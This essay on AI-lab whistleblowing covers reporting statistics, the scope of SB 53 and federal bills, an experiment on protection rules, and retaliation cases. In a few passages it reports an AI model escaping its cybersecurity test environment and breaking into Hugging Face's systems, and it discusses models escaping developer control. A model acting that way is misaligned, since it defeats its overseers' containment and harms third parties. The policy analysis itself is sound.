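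The US Attorney's Office in Philadelphia has told whistleblowers' lawyers that the government joins fewer than 25 percent of qui tam suits. The suits it joins usually end in a payment, but most of those it declines do not.

The share of suits the department joins, about a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of how many accusers are right, because the department also considers how much money is at stake, how strong the legal argument is and whether it has lawyers to spare. If Congress doubled the number of lawyers, the department would probably join more suits even though the accusers would be no more accurate.

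The department's own actions also explain part of the difference in outcomes. Its investigators can compel companies to hand over documents, and a defendant facing the government has more reason to settle. Sometimes the department joins a case only when a settlement is ready to sign, which guarantees that the case counts as a success.

A whistleblower's suit can recover a large sum even after the Justice Department declines to join it. In 2022 the drug company Biogen agreed to pay $900 million to settle allegations that it had paid kickbacks to doctors. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee, had pursued the case for years after the department declined to join. Biogen denied wrongdoing, so the settlement does not prove that he was right. An AI regulator that closes a report for lack of staff should record that reason, or people will later read the closure as a finding that the report was wrong.

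### How frauds come to light

Other researchers study how known frauds were discovered. The most quoted figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips uncovered 43 percent of frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest.

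ACFE asked its members in 2025 to describe the largest fraud by an employee, manager or owner that they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, and 2,402 of them were usable. Each case had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. These rules exclude every tip that turned out to be wrong and every fraud that nobody discovered. Because examiners reported their largest case, the sample may also differ from everyday fraud.

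The 43 percent is therefore the share of known frauds that a tip uncovered, and it doesn't measure how often tips were right. Suppose that examiners looked into 100 frauds and that tips had revealed 43 of them. The figure would be 43 percent whether the companies had received 50 tips or 50,000, although most of the tips would have been right in the first case and almost all of them wrong in the second.

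ACFE's figure shows that auditors and managers miss many frauds until somebody reports them. Those reports often come late, since the typical fraud in the survey had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. That would be far too slow for a warning about a launch three days away.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much larger frauds. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and a few other groups. That left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom.

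For each one, they read about 800 news items to identify who had first brought it to light. Their answer sometimes differed from the popular story. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower, because they were looking for whoever had started the chain of events.

The companies themselves revealed about 30 percent of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the remaining 152.

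| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees rank first at 17 percent, but that is only about 26 of 152 cases. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may be higher, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who then received the credit. They found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. They attribute the difference to the rewards from qui tam suits, which healthcare employees can bring more often because their companies bill the government.

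Employees play a somewhat larger role in ACFE's survey. If tips uncovered 43 percent of frauds and employees supplied 55 percent of those tips, employees' tips uncovered roughly 24 percent of frauds. That share is closer to the one for large corporate frauds than it looks, given that the median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000 and the median penalty in the large corporate frauds was $34 million.

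Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to larger cases. They suggest that the effort of finding information matters less when the stakes are high. A journalist or short seller will spend months investigating a company the size of Enron. This is reassuring for finance, but it probably does not apply to a danger inside an unreleased model.

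### Whether whistleblowers strengthen a case

A tip may help investigators prove a fraud as well as find it. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, examined all 1,133 actions that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2012. At least one whistleblower had complained in 145 of them.

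The researchers compared cases with and without a whistleblower, adjusting for factors such as company size, the length of the violation and the fall in the share price when the violation became public. With a whistleblower, penalties were on average about $77 million higher for companies and $39 million higher for their employees. Prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer. Multiplying the extra penalties by 145 cases gives $16.9 billion, which the researchers describe as money regulators would not have obtained without whistleblowers.

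That conclusion depends on how well the adjustments worked. Before adjustment, whistleblower cases brought an average of about $208 million in penalties, against about $50 million for the others, a gap of $158 million. The adjustments account for about $42 million of the gap, and the researchers credit the remaining $116 million to whistleblowers. If frauds that were worse in ways that share prices and company size do not capture also drew more whistleblowers, some of the $116 million is due to the frauds and not the tips. The researchers found similar effects with a second statistical method meant to address this problem, but no method can fully adjust for unmeasured differences between cases.

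The study also counts complaints made at any time between the start of the violation and the end of the official proceedings, so some of the whistleblowers may have come forward after regulators already knew of the fraud. Every case in the study ended in enforcement, so it leaves out complaints that did not lead to enforcement. It supports the claim that whistleblowers help regulators win cases, but it cannot show how many whistleblowers were right.

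The effect on speed is mixed. In the 2015 version, enforcement took about 10 months longer when a whistleblower was involved, perhaps because investigators had more evidence to examine. The 2018 article, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, again found higher penalties and longer sentences, and also that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both findings on speed can be true if a tip gives investigators an early start on a larger case. An AI regulator could often use the early start, but it could not wait for the larger case to finish before deciding whether a launch was safe.

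### More reports or better-run companies

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed NAVEX's records of more than a million reports from over 1,000 American public companies. Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in reporting, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 percent less in settlements over three years.

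The reports may have caused the improvement by letting managers fix problems before anyone sued. Alternatively, well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case a badly run company would gain little by copying the hotline alone. Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines to companies at random, so their result fits either explanation.

A third influence, the amount of wrongdoing at a company, works in the opposite direction. More wrongdoing should lead to both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make heavy reporting look harmful. Yet the companies with more reports did better, so the benefit of reporting, or of the good management that goes with it, must have outweighed this effect.

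ACFE found that frauds had a median loss of $100,000 and lasted 11 months at organisations with hotlines, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without. But organisations with hotlines may well have better auditors too, and ACFE does not separate the effect of the hotline from that of the auditors.

The number of reports also depends on what a company writes down. In NAVEX's data, organisations that record only web and hotline reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees in 2025. Those that also record emails, conversations with managers and other sources had 2.36. A company could therefore double its apparent volume by recording more sources, even if its employees were no more willing to speak up.

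A company with several sites could run a better test by introducing the same hotline at half of them, chosen at random, and at the other half a year later, then comparing how early each group discovered its problems. AI labs are too few and their serious incidents too rare for such a test to measure the hotline's effect on catastrophes, but it could measure the effect on more frequent outcomes, such as how long a failed safeguard remained unfixed.

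Even if more reports help on average, the result applies less well to a lab with few investigators. Stubben and Welch describe companies across the economy, where a human-resources department can handle many complaints. Their finding is a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, but a lab that invites more reports than it can investigate may still miss serious ones, as the invented lab did.

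### What "false" means in these figures

None of these sources counts proven fabrications. Fabrications appear to be rare, but they would look rare either way, because proving one requires showing that the reporter knew the claim was untrue. Investigators seldom have a reason to do that once they have established that nothing happened. NAVEX has no category for deliberate lies, so it counts both invented accusations and honest mistakes as unsubstantiated.

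Reports that nobody can prove are common. NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that an investigation proved inaccurate, but when two people give opposite accounts of a conversation that nobody else heard, the investigator may close the case as unsubstantiated without knowing who told the truth. The 56 percent of closed reports that the median organisation did not confirm therefore includes some true ones.

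Irrelevant reports are also common, but a report that is irrelevant to one office can be important to another. A correct tip about tax fraud is of little use to a securities regulator. The engineer's report might seem equally irrelevant to a compliance lawyer who looks only for breaches of law.

When Dyck and colleagues tried to remove frivolous lawsuits, they treated a settlement below $3 million as a sign that the company had paid mainly to be rid of the case. This rule is sensible for lawsuits about money, but it has no counterpart for a danger that has not yet caused any loss. They also removed 14 cases in which the company had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known then that things would go badly. AI labs could similarly judge a report by what its author could have known at the time.

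The confirmed cases are uncertain too. Nearly all the large corporate fraud cases were settled without any admission of wrongdoing, and the researchers call them frauds only for convenience.

The largest gap in this evidence is dangers that someone noticed but never reported. They are missing from the SEC's tips, NAVEX's case files and the Justice Department's suits, and ACFE's examiners can describe only frauds that somebody eventually found. A high substantiation rate is therefore less reassuring than NAVEX suggests when it calls one generally a positive sign. An AI lab would have an excellent rate if its staff reported only what they could already prove. But the engineer would then keep quiet about the shortened test until she had obtained the missing results herself, and by then the model would probably be on sale.

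## Defining who may report what, and on how much evidence

A disclosure channel's rules partly determine whether an engineer reports a concern before she has proof. They set the channel's scope, which covers who may use it, who is protected when using it, which dangers count, and how sure a reporter must be (the belief standard).

Scope rules filter out some reports before any reviewer sees them. If a reviewer rejects too many reports, someone can discover the mistake by reopening a sample. But if an employee reads the rules, decides they don't cover her and keeps quiet, there is no report to reopen. Most scope rules let anyone report but withhold legal protection from some reporters, who may then decide that silence is safer.

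### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law bars employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 made this older protection more useful to AI workers by giving developers new legal duties, since workers who report breaches of those duties are protected too.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists several such breaches. A developer breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or if it fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Employees in any job are protected when they report these breaches.

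Where a danger involves no breach, the law protects far fewer people. They are "covered employees", whom SB 53 defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

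- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out dangers from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute.

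| | Breach of the law | Catastrophic risk without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Harm the report must concern | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Belief standard | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

The engineer who noticed the shortened test maintains computers, so she may not be a covered employee. She would be safer reporting a breach of the law. If the company's framework promises a two-week test, or its release summary implies that the team completed one, she may have reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred. The company might have a defence, because SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. She would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds for her belief, even if she turns out to be wrong. However,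 she would have to know all this before reporting, and her real concern is that the model may be dangerous.

SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees may use if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. Good faith requires only honesty, whereas reasonable cause also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person with the same information. LawAI points out that someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion has therefore used the channel properly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies her and retaliates.

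A company could close this gap without waiting for the legislature by promising to protect everyone who uses its channel in good faith. The gap affects people with early, incomplete evidence, whose reports a safety channel most needs.

### Whether a narrow scope gives better reports

The best argument for limiting who may report is that informed people write better reports. LawAI accepts that the employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk. Their reports should need less checking, which matters when few people can investigate.

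The invented lab shows when a narrow scope works. After its campaign, it received 600 reports, 5 of them serious, and could investigate 60. Suppose safety staff filed 150 of the reports, including 4 of the serious ones. If nobody else had reported, the same reviewer could have been more lenient, and the lab would have caught about 3.9 serious reports. With all 600 reports and a reviewer who ranks them, it would have caught about 4. The narrow scope catches almost as many serious reports, and the reviewer reads only a quarter as many in total.

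But if safety staff knew of only 3 of the 5 dangers, the narrow scope would catch about 2.9. A lab cannot easily find out which case it is in, because the people it left out have not told it what they know. Ranking reports is safer because the lab can re-examine those at the bottom.

It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI suggests that security staff might be, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be a critical safety incident. The definition LawAI quotes includes thefts that cause only property loss, but the enacted text requires death or bodily injury, which makes this reading harder to defend. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide who is covered, and a ruling would come too late for an employee with a concern about next week's launch.

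Neither of California's reporting routes covers contractors unless a court treats them as employees. AI companies often hire contractors to run safety evaluations and to red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses). The rule therefore excludes some of the best-informed people, even though it is meant to select reporters who are well informed.

Financial law had a similar problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that two senators who wrote the protection later objected that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. The department rejected many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than its listed parent. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the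 Supreme Court ruled that the Act also covered contractors' employees. Some of the dismissed cases were probably weak for other reasons, but an employee's place in a corporate structure is a poor guide to the quality of her evidence.

California's harm threshold is also difficult to apply. An employee who fears that a model acting on its own could disable a hospital network may not know whether 30 people would die or 300. Thirty deaths would be too few for the employee's report to be protected as a warning of catastrophic risk. Hundreds of deaths would not count either if they came from separate incidents. LawAI notes that the definition also excludes cyberattacks under human direction, whatever their scale.

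A danger to 40 people would still justify an investigation. If a company values each life at $10 million and an investigation would prevent all 40 deaths, it would avoid a $400 million loss. Spending $50,000 on the investigation is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is at least one in 8,000.

A high threshold for reports to the state is defensible, since the attorney general's office cannot examine every hazard in every AI product. But SB 53 applies the same threshold when a covered employee tells her own manager, which uses none of the state's time. Such a threshold mainly discourages people who are unsure whether their concern meets it, and has little effect on someone who is certain that thousands will die.

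### "Substantial and specific danger"

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set no minimum number of deaths. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase, but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have interpreted it for decades. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. New York's labour law already applies a similar standard to private companies, and LawAI notes that it can cover significant harm to one person.

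| | SB 53, without a breach | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | New York labour law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Certain employees | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Public safety and health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National security | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed minimum | Significant harm to one person |
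| Belief standard | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |

The word "specific" still excludes many warnings. Jacob Coxon's warning about the race between AI companies, for example, names no system, test or date, so it would probably not qualify under any of the three laws.

The federal bill also contains a condition that could make it much narrower. As Gitau and colleagues read it, a reporter must show both that a danger exists and that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. They support the bill but want Congress to remove these words, because no other federal whistleblower law has them and an employer could call almost any response appropriate.

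The condition is a sensible attempt to keep out false alarms about dangers the company has already dealt with, but the reporter is often the wrong person to judge whether it has. The engineer, for example, is reporting partly to find out whether the team finished the test. A reviewer can check that after the engineer reports, and her protection shouldn't depend on what the reviewer finds.

The bill's other notable gap concerns outside evaluators. Staff at a research organisation that tests a model before release under a partnership agreement might discover that the AI company published only the favourable results, yet they are neither employees nor contractors of that company. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. This seems a better test than employment status because it depends on who can see the evidence.

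None of the federal proposals had become law by mid-September 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. It was still there in July 2026, with no recorded activity, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for adding contractors, although all three had co-written an analysis a month earlier which found that the original bill already covered independent contractors. They also consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. The Senate's armed services committee sent the defence bill, the *National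 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. In September POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, described the bill as almost done. Congress often finishes it in December, and the amendment will change the law only if the final text includes it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a separate House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), with a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. With some reservation, Sayidali and colleagues credit it with a reasonable-belief standard and protection for both internal and external reports, but they rank Grassley's bill higher. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).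 If that included SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California would depend on the protections in the federal section.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers transparency, audits, incident reporting and catastrophic-risk assessments, with no mention of whistleblowers. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

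### A laboratory test of easy protection

All of these laws and proposals protect people who turn out to be wrong, if their belief was reasonable. Critics worry that employees will exploit this by filing baseless reports to keep their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this idea with 600 people, nearly all of them students, at the University of Hamburg.

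Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed the third party. The employee then chose whether to report. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived and decided whether to pay for an investigation, which in most versions always revealed the truth. If the investigation confirmed misbehaviour, the employer paid a fine of 60 points.

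Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. The computer had assigned half of the employees to be productive and half to be unproductive. Employers profited by replacing unproductive employees, who could therefore expect to lose their jobs unless they had protection.

The researchers varied what an employee had to do to earn protection. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for unproductive employees or their employers, and the second is for productive employees or their employers.

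| What earned protection | Employees who reported real misbehaviour | Employees who reported when there was none | Reports that prosecutors investigated | Employers who misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| Any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| A report that an investigation confirmed | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |
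| A confirmed report, with investigators missing 30% of misbehaviour | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% | 32% / 65% |

Making protection easy to get led more employees to report real misbehaviour. But four out of five unproductive employees filed a report when nothing was wrong, and prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports.

Without protection, employees reported about 70 percent of misbehaviour and prosecutors investigated 93 percent of reports, so about 65 percent of misbehaviour was both reported and investigated. When any report earned protection, employees reported about 92 percent of misbehaviour, but the additional false reports more than offset this gain, and only about 60 percent was both reported and investigated.

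The prosecutors' payoffs explain much of their behaviour. Prosecutors gained 10 points by investigating real misbehaviour rather than ignoring it, and lost 20 by investigating a false report, so an investigation was worthwhile only if the report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. Without protection, 71 percent of reports were true, just above that threshold, but with easy protection only 58 percent were. Prosecutors who had shared money equally in a separate game were more likely to investigate anyway, presumably because they cared about the third party's losses.

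Two small changes to easy protection made little difference, and employees still filed many false reports. In one, a report earned protection only if the prosecutor chose to investigate it, and in the other, the employer also lost 10 points for every investigation. Requiring confirmation made false reports rare, and employees still reported most real misbehaviour.

In *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider compared "belief-based" laws, such as those in the United States, with the stricter "fact-based" approach of countries such as Germany and France, and concluded that fact-based protection led to better outcomes. In 2018, however, they wrote that they were not recommending the variant requiring confirmation as policy, partly because real investigations are slow and sometimes wrong. They cited a German geriatric nurse who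 lost her job after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

### When proof comes too late

The game is weaker evidence for a stricter standard in AI safety. Its prosecutors needed a report to be more likely true than false, whereas the hypothetical lab's threshold was one chance in 2,000. A fall from 71 to 58 percent would not matter at that threshold. The experiment's result is still a concern for labs with too few investigators.

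Every employee in the game also knew for certain whether the employer had misbehaved, so every unfounded report was deliberate. The stricter rule worked well partly because the experiment did not include people with real but incomplete evidence, whom the rule might have silenced.

The game probably also exaggerates the temptation to file a false report. Protected employees in the game could not be dismissed at all, whereas real whistleblower laws generally let an employer dismiss someone for an unrelated reason it can prove. The researchers assumed that every report looked reasonable to the prosecutor, and did not test whether requiring reasonable grounds would have stopped some of the fabricated reports.

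The experiment's version with imperfect investigations most closely resembles AI safety. When investigators missed 30 percent of real misbehaviour, employees with truthful reports were no longer sure of protection. They reported slightly less, though the difference may have been due to chance, and employers misbehaved more. An investigator looking for a danger that has not yet caused harm might miss far more than 30 percent.

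A successful warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose an employee says that a model may escape from its test environment, and the company strengthens the environment before the test. Nobody will know whether the model would have escaped. If protection required proof, she would be protected only if the company had ignored her and the model had escaped.

Part of the fact-based approach can still be useful if a channel records the reported facts separately from the danger the reporter infers from them. A company could then investigate reports with confirmed facts first, and still protect a reporter whose facts turn out to be wrong if she had reasonable grounds to believe them.

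### Foreseeing the Hugging Face break-in

A case from 2026 shows how much the wording matters. During tests of its cybersecurity abilities, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand.

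Suppose this employee runs servers in California and notices that the test environment has an internet connection the test does not need. She cannot name the vulnerability, because nobody has discovered it yet. If "specific" meant identifying the exact flaw, no one could have given a protected warning. Naming the test, the connection and how a model might use it should be enough.

Her concern fits two kinds of incident that SB 53 lists, a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. The harm requirement is harder to meet, because a break-in at one software company might not injure anyone or cost $1 billion. She would have to argue that a model capable of such a break-in could do far worse elsewhere. OpenAI could also argue that someone who runs servers is not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor doing the same work would probably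 have no protection.

She would have a stronger claim if OpenAI's published framework promised to isolate such tests and the company was not doing so, because any employee may report a breach of the framework. But this also means that employees have fewer breaches to report when their company's framework is vague. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models after the incident. Such rules would make some unsafe test environments illegal, and so protect more employees without changing any whistleblower law.

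New York's law would not require her to predict a catastrophe, but she might struggle to show that a break-in at a software company threatens public health or safety. Grassley's bill and the defence amendment fit her case better, because they also cover national security and do not limit protection to safety staff. Under Grassley's bill, OpenAI could still answer that an isolated test environment was an appropriate response to the danger. If she worked for an outside evaluator, the bill might not cover her. The reasonable-belief standard in these proposals and in the Great American draft would let her report if she had sensible grounds for thinking the model might escape, without having to prove that it would.

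A good-faith standard would protect the reporter most reliably, but it could also bring in many weaker reports, because staff could raise a similar worry about almost any test of a model's hacking skills. The company can handle these by asking each reporter which test and which connection they mean. An engineer could then check within an hour or so whether the test needs the connection, and remove the connection if it doesn't. Because the check is so quick, the company has little reason to demand more certainty from reporters.

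## Protecting the people who report

Even a legally protected employee may expect to end up worse off for reporting. Suppose the engineer who noticed the shortened test thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her managers will push her out for reporting it, and that leaving would cost her $1 million in stock and pay. Her expected loss from reporting is then $200,000, four times what the hypothetical lab spends on an investigation. If she is right about the danger, other people get nearly all the benefit.

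Retaliation hurts an employee as much when her evidence is weak as when it is strong. But someone who is 10 percent sure of a danger can expect to do only a tenth as much good by reporting it as someone with proof, so fear of retaliation deters early warnings first. It also deters people with rare knowledge. A reporter is hard to identify if hundreds of employees could have seen the danger, but much easier to identify if only six had access to the logs that showed it. The best-informed employees are therefore often the easiest to identify, though it is less certain that they also have the most to lose.

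### What happened to people who reported

In the large corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 37 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Of the about 17 whose names became known, 82 percent lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. A lawyer for James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

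Seventeen people is a very small sample, and retaliation may not explain every case. Wrongful-dismissal suits accompanied 29 percent of the cases, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired someone for complaining internally or a fired employee had exposed the fraud in revenge. But the sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet, probably including those who expected the worst treatment. The researchers therefore think their figures understate the average harm people would suffer for speaking up.

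*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) examined a much larger group, up to 1,168 people who had brought qui tam suits. According to the employees' own complaints, companies fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16 percent, threatened them in 10 percent and demoted them in 6 percent. Only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. The risk for an average reporter is probably lower, because employees whose companies listen and treat them well have little reason to sue.

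The longer-term losses were smaller. The researchers traced 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found that they took about a year on average to find a new job. The new job was at least as good as the old one in 52 percent of cases, though 35 percent changed industry. The researchers also estimated that the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than those of similar colleagues from the same companies, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. The income data came from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they would not show a large pay cut if the person did not move.

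Rank-and-file employees suffered most of these losses. Managers did not appear to lose much, which counts against the idea that the best-placed insiders always have the most to lose.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether people report more when they have less to fear, which the figures above don't show. They used large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly without making a workplace more dangerous. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

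Fear had therefore kept some people from reporting real hazards. Complaints may still have become less accurate on average. If complaints rose from 100 to 150 and confirmed violations from 40 to 50, for example, the share confirmed would fall from 40 to 33 percent even though the regulator found ten more hazards. A lab that reduces fear should expect more warnings and more work for its investigators.

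### Pressures inside AI companies

AI companies pay many employees partly in stock that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, in stages over several years. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million if the company dismissed her after one year. That is several hundred times the yearly loss Dey and colleagues estimated, and it could hit senior staff at least as hard as junior staff. Transformer notes that most of OpenAI's staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts.

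Few companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher who reports her employer may have to apply to its competitors, where her former managers may have friends. LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. SB 53 does not protect a reporter's family from retaliation, whereas the European Union's whistleblower directive does.

Foreign staff who are fired for reporting may also have to leave the country. An employee on an H-1B, a common US work visa tied to an employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A court is unlikely to decide a retaliation case in that time.

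Confidentiality terms can keep employees quiet even after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later signed the open letter on the right to warn, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. OpenAI backed down after press coverage that May, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

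In July of that year, insiders raised a second problem. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October.

OpenAI's terms could have silenced departing employees even if the company never took back any equity, because each employee had to decide whether to risk losing theirs. A company that drops such terms should write to everyone who signed them, because former employees who don't hear about the change will still think they have to keep quiet.

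### Dismissals with two explanations

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after a leave of absence. She had opposed its planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency, a news site. Beiermeister called that allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

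Headlines such as Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* can lead readers to connect the executive's firing with her opposition. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. This timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety executives raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal would follow one. Better evidence would be the date of the discrimination complaint against her, whether the people who judged it knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. The public accounts do not settle these points. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company takes a message from how hard retaliation is to prove.

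Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

The researchers gave a different account in a public letter and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers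 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

This dispute seems to be partly about what staff were allowed to share. OpenAI could have reduced the doubt by giving everyone who worked with METR a written list of what they could send and the name of someone who could approve exceptions. The law may do little to protect the researchers for what they told METR, because California protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and an outside evaluator is neither. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns with their managers.

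xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faces a similar accusation. A former engineer says in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A court has yet to test his claim.

A dismissal can deter other staff from raising concerns, whatever its true cause. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Privacy rules may stop a company from fully explaining a dismissal, but the company could let an outside reviewer examine the file and tell staff whether any report had influenced the decision.

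### Confidential and anonymous reports

An employee has less to fear if her managers do not know that she reported. In a confidential report, the recipient knows her name and promises to limit who else learns it, while in an anonymous report even the recipient does not know her name.

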